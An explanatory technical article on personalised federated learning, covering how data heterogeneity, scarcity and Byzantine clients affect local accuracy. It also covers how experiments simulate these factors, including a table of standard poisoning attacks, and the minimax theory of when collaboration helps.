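# How data heterogeneity, data scarcity and adversarial clients determine local accuracy in personalised federated learning

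## What is local accuracy, and which three things lower it?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Many parties, such as phones, banks or hospitals, train on their own records and exchange only the results. Ordinary federated learning produces one model for everybody, while personalised federated learning gives each party its own model, meant for that party's data.

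McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, where the messages people type would help to train a better keyboard. Because messages are private, they proposed leaving the messages on the device. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, widened the definition to include organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, that want a model trained on their combined records but cannot share those records. Hospitals are the usual example.

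### Clients, server and rounds

The parties are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter.

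Training proceeds in rounds. In the typical round that Avent and colleagues describe, the server selects some clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates to change the shared model. A model for phones may need 500 to 10,000 rounds. In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed, each client takes several training steps before it sends back its parameters. The server then averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to clients with more examples.

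This procedure aims for a low average loss over all clients, which can hide poor results at individual clients. Suppose ten hospitals want to predict whether a patient on a ventilator will cope with less support. Among patients with one particular pattern of readings, 80% cope at nine of the hospitals and only 30% at the tenth, which treats sicker people (the numbers are invented). A shared model that receives only the readings must give the same answer everywhere, and the best single answer is "will cope". That answer is right 75% of the time on average across the hospitals, but only 30% of the time at the tenth. Training alone on enough patients, the tenth hospital would have learned the opposite answer and been right 70% of the time.

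Real clients meet the same problem. In *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, a study of COVID-19 deaths at three Taiwanese hospital branches, a model trained in Taipei scored 0.96 on Taipei's patients. After federation the score there fell to 0.90, while the other two branches improved. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and compared it with the model each user had trained alone. The shared model was worse for 7,377 users, about 9%, who therefore had no reason to take part.

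### Local risk and local accuracy

The definitions here follow Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*. There are *n* clients, and client *i* holds *m* examples, each an input *x* (the readings) with its correct output *y* (whether the patient coped). The examples come from the client's local distribution, $\mathcal{D}_i$, which is the whole source of cases the client faces: for a hospital, the patients who will arrive next year as much as those already on file. The local risk of a model with parameters θ is its expected loss on a fresh case from that source,

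$$\mathcal{R}_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction and ℓ the loss on one case. No client can compute this, because no client has seen all its future cases. What it can compute is the empirical loss, the average over the *m* examples it holds:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_i}\ell(h_\theta(x), y),$$

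with $S_i$ standing for the client's own dataset.

Local accuracy, the everyday counterpart of local risk, is the share of correct predictions that a client's own model makes on new data from that client's distribution. Unless stated otherwise, it is averaged over the honest clients, meaning those that follow the procedure. Many medical studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), because accuracy can make a poor model look good when one outcome is rare. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

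Local accuracy is defined on new examples because a model with many parameters can fit the quirks of its training examples, or even memorise them, and so reach a low empirical loss but a high local risk. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, call the difference between loss on the training examples and loss on unseen data from the same clients the out-of-sample gap. They separate it from the participation gap, the further change in loss on clients that never took part in training. Local accuracy here concerns participating clients, so only the out-of-sample gap applies. Measuring that gap requires held-out data. Yu and colleagues, for instance, ordered each user's posts by time, trained on the first nine tenths and tested on the rest.

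Local accuracy also depends on whose new data the test uses. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), clients adjusted a shared model for recognising human activities to their own data. The personalised models scored above 0.8 on the clients' own test sets but only 0.55 to 0.7 on a test set drawn from all clients, where the shared model scored 0.81. On the second test alone, personalisation looks harmful, but it did not harm clients that will only use the model on their own cases.

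### Training alone, training together and the ground between

A client's two extreme options are local training, in which it minimises only its own empirical loss, and full collaboration, in which all clients train one shared model. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026) tried both on a real version of the ventilator problem, with 24,521 patients in five intensive-care databases. They also trained a reference model on the pooled records, which ordinary hospitals could not do. The table gives the AUROC of each model on each site's own test patients.

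| Database | Successful outcomes | Local training | Federated | Pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 35% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 46% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg | 40% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bern | 18% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 20% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Local training beat the federated model at every site, by 0.01 to 0.05. A model trained on all the sites' pooled records did not beat local training at any site, but it trailed by at most 0.01. Differences between the hospitals therefore may not explain the whole federated shortfall. Much of it probably came from the way this system merged the sites' models, which were collections of decision trees that the server joined together instead of averaging.

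Personalisation covers the ground between the extremes. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning* (2020), an early method, gives each user a mixture of a local and a global model. Allouah and colleagues mix the losses instead. Client *i* minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the average empirical loss of the honest clients and λ, the collaboration level, runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 this is local training and at λ = 1 it is full collaboration. With ten honest hospitals and λ = 0.5, a hospital's own records carry 55% of the weight (half directly, plus a tenth of the other half) and each of the other nine carries 5%.

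Other forms of personalisation keep each client's model close to a shared one, or share only some of the parameters. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a personalised method used across 25 medical centres, 24 of which did better than when they trained alone. The standard deviation of AUROC between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020. The comparison did not include an ordinary shared model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from personalisation and how much from having more data.

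### What pulls local accuracy down

**Heterogeneity** is the degree to which the honest clients' distributions differ. It makes other clients' data misleading. This was the tenth hospital's problem, and more data would not have fixed it. With ten times as many patients at every hospital, the best single answer would still be wrong for 70% of the tenth hospital's patients with that pattern. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an irreducible bias and considers a single shared model statistically inappropriate under heterogeneity.

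The size of the effect depends on the clients. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, two hospital centres in Florida each trained a model to predict long stays in intensive care. The Gainesville model scored 0.90 on its own patients and 0.82 on Jacksonville's, while the Jacksonville model scored 0.89 on its own patients and 0.79 on Gainesville's. A federated model scored 0.90 in Gainesville, the same as the local model, and 0.87 in Jacksonville, 0.02 below the local model. Clients whose models transfer badly to each other may therefore lose little accuracy by training together.

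**Data scarcity** means that *m* is too small for the difficulty of the task. If each of the invented hospitals has only five patients with the pattern in question, a hospital that trains alone predicts whatever happened to most of its five. At one of the nine similar hospitals, the majority is misleading about 6% of the time, which lowers the expected accuracy from 80% to about 76.5%. Pooling the fifty patients almost eliminates this risk for those nine. The tenth hospital, training alone, learns the wrong rule about one time in six. Its expected accuracy is about 63%, which is poor but still about twice what the shared model would give it. A real model has to learn many such patterns from the same few records.

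In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of local data at three American health systems. At the smallest sizes, a model trained at the other two systems generally beat the local one. Local training became competitive after roughly 3,000 examples, though this threshold varied by site and measure. With the full training sets of about 15,000 to 46,000 hospital stays, the better federated method differed from local training by less than 0.01 AUROC at every site. The researchers suggest that outside records may be only weakly relevant to a given hospital, or may even conflict with its own.

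Clients with less data have more to gain from federated training. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* covers measuring spinal and pelvic angles from medical images. For one angle, two hospitals with few images had average errors of 11.1° and 16.5° when they trained alone, and 5.4° and 6.9° with federated averaging. Two hospitals with large collections did nearly as well alone as with federated averaging.

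**Adversarial clients** make the shared information untrustworthy, because they can send the others anything and nobody knows which clients they are. Researchers also call them Byzantine, after a 1982 puzzle retold in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019). In the puzzle, several generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger whether to attack a city, and some of them are likely to be traitors. A Byzantine client need not be malicious. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists software bugs, hardware defects and hacked machines among the causes, and also counts a machine that holds maliciously labelled data as Byzantine.

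The number of adversarial clients is *f*, and the adversarial fraction is *f*/*n*. Theory usually assumes *f* < *n*/2, because if half the clients were adversarial, they could pass themselves off as the honest half. Under plain averaging, a single adversary can greatly lower accuracy. If one of the nine similar hospitals reports a thousand invented patients who all failed to cope, the pooled records favour "will not cope", and accuracy at the other eight drops from 80% to 20%.

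The usual defence is robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits how far a minority can move the result, for example by taking their median instead of their mean. It can also lower accuracy for honest clients such as the tenth hospital, whose updates look odd too. Toso and colleagues note that when honest clients differ, the server cannot tell honest difference from attack. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the median on the Reddit data, the share of users whose own model beat the shared one rose from 9% to 52%. They had simulated no attack, so the defence alone caused the loss in accuracy. Personalisation then recovered much of that loss. After each user had adapted the robust model to their own text, it beat the locally trained model for 80% of users.

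### Why the three belong together

Data scarcity gives clients a reason to collaborate, while heterogeneity and adversarial clients are reasons not to. A client cannot choose its collaboration level λ sensibly from its own sample size *m* alone, or from the fraction of adversarial clients *f*/*n* alone. Allouah and colleagues call the three the "main factors that impact the local performance" and describe the conflict in terms of two errors. Adding honest clients' data narrows the gap between training loss and local risk, but adversaries add an error to the training itself, which grows with heterogeneity and can cancel the benefit.

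The factors also interact. The more the honest clients differ, the harder it is to tell a false update from an honest one. Scarcity has a similar effect, because updates computed from a handful of records differ by chance even when the hospitals' patients are alike. In the error bound of Toso and colleagues, the damage from adversaries includes a term that shrinks as each client's sample grows. An experiment that varies the adversarial fraction with plentiful, similar data will therefore underestimate the damage that the same fraction does to clients with small, dissimilar datasets.

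Researchers disagree somewhat on whether one remedy can address both reasons not to collaborate, which are differences between honest clients' data and the presence of adversaries. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses personalisation for the first and robust aggregation for the second, and treats neither as a substitute for the other. This fits its method, which gives every client a personal last layer but trains the rest of the model jointly, so an adversary can still affect the shared layers. The collaboration level λ instead scales the influence of everything a client receives from others. Lowering λ therefore reduces the effect of both misleading data and false updates, but also loses some of the honest clients' help. At λ = 0, adversaries cannot affect the client, which learns only from its own *m* examples.

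## How do experiments set and measure each factor?

Researchers can seldom change one factor in a real federation while keeping the other two fixed, so most experiments simulate the clients. Researchers divide a public dataset among *n* simulated clients and make *f* of them adversarial. They usually vary heterogeneity through the Dirichlet parameter α, scarcity through the sample size *m*, and adversarial presence through the fraction *f*/*n*. None of these parameters exactly matches the corresponding quantity in the theory, and changing one often changes another.

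### Dealing out unequal classes

A draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a set of random shares that add up to 1, such as one share for each of ten classes. A computer draws them by generating ten independent positive random numbers (from a gamma distribution with shape α) and dividing each by their total. One or two shares are usually much larger than the rest when α is small, but all ten become nearly equal when α is large.

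Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, applied this to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each of their 100 clients drew its own share for each class and then received 500 images in those proportions. As α approaches 0, each client's images tend towards a single class, and as α grows, all clients tend towards the same mixture. The table shows a typical draw for one client at three values of α (the counts are illustrative).

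| α for each class | Images of each of the ten classes | Distance from equal shares | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 339, 0, 3, 34, 0, 33, 0, 0, 91, 0 | 1.32 | 68% |
| 3 | 49, 22, 80, 35, 106, 57, 14, 66, 42, 29 | 0.44 | 21% |
| 100 | 52, 47, 59, 45, 50, 48, 55, 42, 53, 49 | 0.08 | 12% |

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the client's class shares and the population's, as in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020). It ranges from 0 to 2.

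Published values of α are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by each class's share of the population, so with ten balanced classes each class gets a tenth of it. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α, as the table does. With ten balanced classes and α = 0.1, two random images from the same client show the same class 92% of the time under the first convention and 55% of the time under the second. Descriptions of heterogeneity also vary. *Rethinking LoRA* calls α = 0.5 severe, while *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses 0.1 for strong heterogeneity.

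An older method fixes the number of classes per client. McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into pieces and gave each client two pieces. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) also describes an extreme version with one class per client. Toso and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with two classes each. If a client's two classes are equally common, its distance from equal shares is 1.6, so all clients are about equally skewed, whereas a Dirichlet split produces a mix of mildly and extremely skewed clients.

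Natural splits keep data in the groups where it arose. Toso and colleagues also used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, and exam scores divided among 139 schools. Writers form the same letter differently, which the share of each class does not capture. Experimenters cannot adjust this heterogeneity, but they can estimate it. In the exam data, predicting each school's own average gave a squared error 11% lower than predicting the overall average, so most of the variation lies within schools.

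### What the theory measures instead

To include heterogeneity in an error bound, theorists have to express it as a quantity that affects learning. They use at least three such quantities, and the same set of clients can score high on one and low on another.

The most direct is the distance between the clients' best models. In the simplest problem that Allouah and colleagues study, each client estimates the mean $\mu_i$ of its own data, so its best model is that mean. The spread of the true means over the honest clients $\mathcal{C}$ is then

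$$\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\|\mu_i-\bar\mu_{\mathcal{C}}\|^2,$$

where $\bar\mu_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the average of the honest clients' means. An experimenter can set this directly. Allouah and colleagues drew the means from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation from 0 to 4.

The discrepancy Φ compares how the same model performs on two sources of data. It must satisfy, for every model θ,

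$$\Phi(\mathcal{D}_i,\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{C}}) \ge \big|\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_i(\theta)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the average local risk of the honest clients. Take the ten invented hospitals and count each wrong prediction as a loss of 1. For patients with the pattern in question, the rule "will cope" has a risk of 0.70 at the tenth hospital and 0.25 on average. The opposite rule has 0.30 and 0.75. The gap is 0.45 either way, so Φ is 0.45 for the tenth hospital. For each of the other nine it is 0.05.

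Gradient dissimilarity, *G*, concerns training. It bounds how far the honest clients' gradients lie from their average, at every θ:

$$G^2 \ge \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big\|^2.$$

An adversary can hide a false update within this spread, so *G* appears in bounds on the damage from adversaries. A single *G* is sometimes too strict. Suppose two clients have the losses θ² and 3θ². Both losses are lowest at θ = 0, so the clients have the same best model. But their gradients, 2θ and 6θ, each differ from the average, 4θ, by 2θ, which grows without limit as θ does. The (*G*, *B*) form adds $B^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta)\|^2$ to $G^2$, which allows honest clients' gradients to differ more where the average gradient is large. In this example, *G* = 0 and *B* = 0.5 are enough. Allouah and colleagues use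 *G* alone but confine θ to a bounded set.

Of these three, α puts an upper limit on Φ. If clients differ only in their class shares, each client's risk is an average of the same ten class error rates, weighted differently for each client. In that case, for a loss between 0 and 1, Φ need not exceed half the distance in the table, which is 0.66, 0.22 and 0.04 for the three draws.

We can infer little about each client's best model from α. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whichever client holds it, so a flexible enough model that recognises all ten classes could serve every client well, even at α = 0.1. The tenth hospital's problem, where the same readings call for the opposite prediction, does not arise. Experiments that only skew the labels therefore leave out one of the strongest reasons for personalisation.

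*G* usually rises as α falls, because a client whose data are mostly cats pushes a partly trained model towards predicting "cat". But *G* also depends on the model and the stage of training, so no general formula converts α into *G*.

*G* also depends on *m*, because Allouah and colleagues define it on empirical losses, so chance differences between small samples count as heterogeneity. In their default mean-estimation setting, each client has 20 values with a standard deviation of 15, which gives its sample mean a variance of 11.25. The true means have a variance of only 4, so nearly three quarters of the variance between sample means is sampling noise. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) defines the same bound on expected losses and uses a separate term for noise.

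### Sample size and the difficulty of the task

Setting *m* is easy. Allouah and colleagues, for example, gave clients 32, 128 or 256 examples in different classification experiments. But the same *m* can be plenty for one task and far too small for another.

In mean estimation, the squared error of a client working alone is σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of its data and *m* is its number of examples. Twenty examples with σ = 15 therefore give about the same error as 85 examples with σ = 31. Allouah and colleagues used this relation to vary scarcity by raising σ from 1 to 31 while keeping *m* at 20.

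For classification, they measure difficulty by the pseudo-dimension of the model family, written Pdim. When the loss counts errors, this is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear rules with *d* inputs and a constant, it is *d* + 1. With *m* examples, the error from limited data grows roughly as $\sqrt{\mathrm{Pdim}/m}$. At 128 examples, this square root is 0.18 for rules with three inputs and 0.49 for rules with thirty. The rules with thirty inputs would need 992 examples to reach 0.18.

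This measure works badly for neural networks. The network that Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has more than four million parameters, and the formula would predict failure at sample sizes where such networks often do well. For neural networks, the accuracy of local training at a given *m* is a better measure of scarcity.

A client can also have plenty of data overall but too little of one class. *FedLTLib* (2026) therefore sets the imbalance between common and rare classes separately from α. If all clients have the same imbalanced mix of classes, there is no heterogeneity between them, but each may still have too few examples of the rare classes.

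### Counting the adversaries

In a large federation the server samples only some clients in each round, so the share of adversaries among the sampled clients can differ from *f*/*n*. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are adversarial and the server draws ten at random. On average three of the ten are adversaries, but in about 14% of rounds at least five are, and then no aggregation rule can guarantee protection. With ten adversaries among the 100, this happens in only about 0.07% of rounds, but the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 50%.

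Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues derive how many clients to sample per round so that, with a chosen probability, the adversaries' share stays below a chosen level in every round. For 1,000 rounds and a 99% probability, their formula gives about 37 clients per round if 10% of all clients are adversarial and the aggregation rule tolerates 40%. It gives about 230 if 30% are adversarial and the rule tolerates 45%.

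Many experiments fix which clients take part, so the number of adversaries doesn't vary between rounds. Toso and colleagues had 50 honest and five adversarial clients in every round of their image experiments. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed participation can make attackers look stronger than they are. If ten clients are drawn at random from 100, an attacker would have to control roughly 70 to be 99% sure of at least four places in a round. Random sampling therefore makes attacks less consistent, but adversaries still occasionally dominate a round.

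### What adversarial clients send

An experiment has to pick specific attacks. These are the common choices:

| Attack | What the adversarial clients send | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | The reverse of an honest update | Slows learning; an enlarged version can undo it and drive accuracy down to guessing |
| Random updates | Noise, often large | Makes training erratic under plain averaging; robust aggregation removes much of the noise |
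| Label poisoning | Updates computed faithfully from wrong labels | Makes the model confuse classes, usually with milder damage |
| Model replacement | An update large enough to outweigh all the others | Installs the attacker's model, which may fail only on inputs the attacker chose |
| ALIE ("a little is enough") | The honest average, shifted by less than the normal spread | Adds a small error in every round, which builds up even under robust aggregation |
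| Fall of Empires | The honest average, reversed and rescaled | Turns the combined update backwards, so training stalls or reverses |
| Mimic | Copies of one honest client's update | Pulls the model towards that client at the expense of the others |

Sign flipping is a relatively weak attack when clients don't also enlarge their updates. If 30% of clients reverse otherwise similar updates, the average shrinks to 40% of its honest size but still points the right way. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) tests sign flipping without enlargement, alongside an attack that multiplies updates by ten and another that corrupts half of a client's labels. Label poisoning often follows a fixed rule. In the version that *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes, labels of 0 become 9 and labels of 1 become 8 in a task with ten digit classes.

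ALIE, which Shejwalkar and colleagues call LIE, does more harm when clients' data are more heterogeneous. The adversary estimates the average and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then sends the average shifted by *z* standard deviations. If the honest values for one parameter average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and *z* is 0.7, the adversary can send −0.4, which has the wrong sign. If those values follow a bell curve, about a quarter of honest clients will send an even lower value. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the adversary would send 0.93, which does almost no harm. Mimic also does little when all honest clients are alike.

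An experiment with one attack measures accuracy only under that attack, and a cleverer adversary might reduce it further. Allouah and colleagues mostly used sign flipping, and in some tests they also used an automatically tuned form of Fall of Empires.

### Which fractions are realistic?

Tests usually make between 10% and 45% of clients adversarial. Allouah and colleagues went up to 9 of 20 clients, or 45%. *FIDELIS* (2025) raised the fraction from 5% to 45% in steps of ten percentage points, and *OptiGradTrust* assumes at most 30%.

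Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that compromising fractions of clients as high as 25% made no sense for phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to compromise 250 million devices. Buying phones would cost about $25 each, and an insider who could compromise that many could probably control the server as well. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only corrupt training data and 0.01% for those who manipulate updates directly. Chen and colleagues test 1% to 10%, with random sampling.

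Neither range applies to a small federation of hospitals or banks, where one adversary among 20 members is already 5% and one among five is 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Their argument applies less well to accidents. In a federation of ten hospitals, a faulty data export at one makes it a Byzantine client and raises *f*/*n* to 10%. Fractions of 5% to 20% are therefore plausible for small federations, while 45% is mainly a stress test.

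### When changing one factor changes another

Lowering α increases heterogeneity, but it can also make each client's local task easier. A client with two equally common classes can reach 50% accuracy by guessing, whereas a client with ten reaches 10%. In the draw at α = 0.1, always predicting the most common class scores 68%. Local accuracy can therefore rise as clients become more different, even if collaboration does not improve. Comparing methods at the same α avoids this problem, as long as local training is one of the methods compared.

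This holds only if each client's test data have the same mix of classes as its training data. Allouah and colleagues gave each client a test set with the same class shares as its training set. Hsu and colleagues, who studied a single shared model, tested it on all ten classes equally. Drawing new test shares with the same α would not ensure a match, because at α = 0.1 a second draw usually favours different classes.

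A Dirichlet split can also alter *m*. Hsu and colleagues fixed every client at 500 images, but *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) and *FedLTLib* split each class among the clients instead, so a client's total depends on chance. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 20 clients gives each an average of 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 80 images at α = 100, 440 at α = 3 and 2,000 at α = 0.1. At low α, some clients end up with very little data, and a drop in their accuracy may come from scarcity. *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments* (2024) separates scarcity from class skew by defining a split in which client sizes vary while class shares stay the same. Splitting a fixed dataset among ten times as many clients also cuts the average *m* to a tenth.

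Raising *f* at a fixed *n* replaces honest clients with adversaries. With 20 clients, going from *f* = 0 to *f* = 9 leaves 11 honest clients and shrinks the pooled honest data by 45%. Accuracy would probably fall somewhat even if the nine adversaries sent nothing. In one experiment, Toso and colleagues instead kept *f* at five and varied the number of honest clients, but this also changed *f*/*n*, from 9% with 50 honest clients to 33% with ten. A cleaner design keeps the honest clients and their data fixed, adds adversaries, and includes a run in which the added clients send nothing.

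## If all clients are honest, when does a client with little data gain from the others?

When a client with few examples trains alone, its model depends heavily on which ones it happened to collect. Statisticians call the resulting error variance. Using data from other honest clients reduces the variance but adds bias, a systematic error that comes from heterogeneity between clients and doesn't shrink as the others collect more data. The client gains from the others when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

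### The trade-off in estimating a mean

Recall that a client estimating its own true mean from *m* values with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/*m* when it works alone. If all *n* clients average their values together, the variance falls to σ²/(*nm*), but the result now estimates the clients' common mean. Averaged over clients, this adds the spread of the true means, Δ²:

$$\text{alone: } \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad\qquad \text{together: } \frac{\sigma^2}{nm} + \Delta^2.$$

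In the default setting of Allouah and colleagues, the clients' true means have a variance of 4, and a client that uses only its own 20 values has an error of 11.25. Averaging with 19 other honest clients would lower the error to 4.4, of which 0.56 is variance and about 3.8 is bias. If each client had 400 values, a client alone would have an error of only 0.56, while the error of the shared average would still be about 3.8.

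Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derived exact errors for this problem and treated the clients as players who may join or leave a group. Let τ² be the variance of the distribution of the clients' true means. If all clients hold the same number of examples, *m*, each new member lowers everyone's error when *m* is below σ²/τ² and raises it when *m* is above. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of clients, so clients with equal amounts of data should either all train together or all train alone.

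Their main example has σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, so the threshold is ten examples. The table gives the expected squared error per client for three clients, using their formulas.

| Examples per client | Alone | Two clients together | All three together | Best mix of own and shared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

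In the last column, each client combines its own estimate with the shared one. The best weight on the shared estimate is σ²/(σ² + *m*τ²), which is 0.67 with five examples and 0.29 with 25. For mean estimation with squared loss, this weight equals the collaboration level λ. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that the best mix always beats local training. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) reached the same conclusion for estimating a single number, under minimal assumptions about the data.

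But the gain shrinks as *m* grows. With 100 examples per client, the best mix lowers the error by only about 6%. The error is quadratic in λ, so a client does worse than it would alone once λ exceeds twice its best value. With 25 examples, that limit is 0.57. The best λ also depends on σ² and τ², which a real client usually doesn't know.

Clients of unequal size can want different partners. Suppose two clients have five examples each and a third has 25. The two small clients each have an error of 1.50 if they pair up and 1.55 if the large client joins them, because its data make up 71% of the pool and its true mean is, on average, as far from theirs as theirs are from each other. The large client would prefer to join just one small client, lowering its error from 0.40 alone to 0.39. The only stable outcome is that the small clients pair up and the large one stays alone.

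These figures are averages over the clients that could have taken part, so a client whose true mean is far from the others', like the tenth hospital, can do much worse than the formula predicts.

Their results also cover linear regression, where a model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products. The variance grows with the number of inputs, while the bias adds up only over the coefficients that differ between clients. If clients differ in the coefficient of only one of twenty equally scaled inputs, the threshold is twenty times higher than if they differ by that amount in all twenty coefficients.

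### The theorem of the alternative

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, asked how well any method could do on a much broader class of problems. They assume the loss is bounded, smooth and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards around a single best model. This covers mean estimation and some regression, but not neural networks. They also assume clients hold roughly equal amounts of data.

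Heterogeneity is again the distance between the clients' best models. *R*² bounds the squared distance from each client's best model to the average of those models. The error is the excess risk, meaning the amount by which a client's local risk exceeds that of its best model. The analysis is minimax: it judges each method by its worst result over all problems with a given *R*, and asks how good that worst result can be. For each client, the answer is of the order of

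$$\min\left(R^2, \frac{1}{m}\right) + \frac{1}{nm}.$$

The last term is the error from learning from a finite pool of *nm* examples, which remains even if all clients are identical. The first term is the error from not knowing exactly how a client differs from the rest. In the worst case, the other clients' data contain no information about this difference, so the client must rely on its own *m* examples, from which it can estimate its best model to within a squared distance of about 1/*m*. If *R*² is smaller than that, the client does better to ignore the difference, which gives an error of about *R*².

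Depending on *R*², at least one of two simple methods reaches this limit up to constants. Federated averaging has an error of order *R*² + 1/(*nm*) and reaches the limit when *R*² is below about 1/*m*. Local training has an error of order 1/*m* and reaches it when *R*² is above that. Near the boundary, both do. With 100 clients and 50 examples each, 1/*m* is 0.02 and 1/(*nm*) is 0.0002. The table sets all constants to 1.

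| Spread *R*² | Federated averaging | Local training | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.002 | 0.0022 | 0.02 | 0.0022 |
| 0.02 | 0.0202 | 0.02 | 0.0202 |
| 0.2 | 0.2002 | 0.02 | 0.0202 |

Collaboration cuts the error of identical clients by a factor of 100, and that of clients with a spread of 0.002 by a factor of nine. At a spread of 0.02 there is no gain, and at 0.2 the shared model has ten times the error of local training. Adding more clients barely changes this, since going from 100 clients to 10,000 would reduce the shared model's error at a spread of 0.002 only from 0.0022 to 0.0020. Doubling each client's data would halve the spread at which local training becomes better.

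In principle, a client could run both methods and keep whichever does better on held-out data, without ever estimating *R*.

### What "up to constants" hides

The minimax result ignores constant factors such as two or ten, so it treats errors of 0.01 and 0.02 as equally good, although the difference would matter to most hospitals. In mean estimation with many clients, the best mix of local and pooled estimates cuts the error of the better one by at most half, and it does so exactly where the better choice switches from one to the other, at *m* = σ²/τ².

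The constants can also contain much larger factors. One constant measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and the bound for a single client under federated averaging has its square in the denominator. In the logistic regression problem that Chen, Zheng and colleagues use for their lower limit, this constant shrinks exponentially as the inputs and the range of allowed models grow. When both are fairly modest, it is 0.018, which multiplies the bound by about 3,000. The switch "near" *R*² = 1/*m* could therefore be far from that value in a particular problem.

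The analysis also concerns the worst case, so it ignores helpful structure. Suppose the 100 clients form two very different groups of 50, and clients within a group are identical. *R*² is large, so under the theorem, local training is the better choice, with an error of about 0.02. If the clients knew their groups, each group could pool its 2,500 examples and reach about 0.0004. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some problem with the same *R* is as hard as the formula implies. Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice.

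They also analysed FedProx, an intermediate method that trains a personal model for each client but penalises its distance from a shared one. Their bound for FedProx was weaker than the theoretical limit at moderate heterogeneity. At a spread of 0.002 in the example above, it gives about 0.0065 instead of 0.0022. They suspected that the gap came from their proof and conjectured that FedProx is optimal. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) later studied another method that learns global and local models together. It shows that the error changes continuously between the two extremes, and proves that the personal models reach the best possible rate. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen et al., 2023), the journal version of the 2021 paper, reports that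 federated averaging followed by further training on each client's own data is also optimal under extra conditions.

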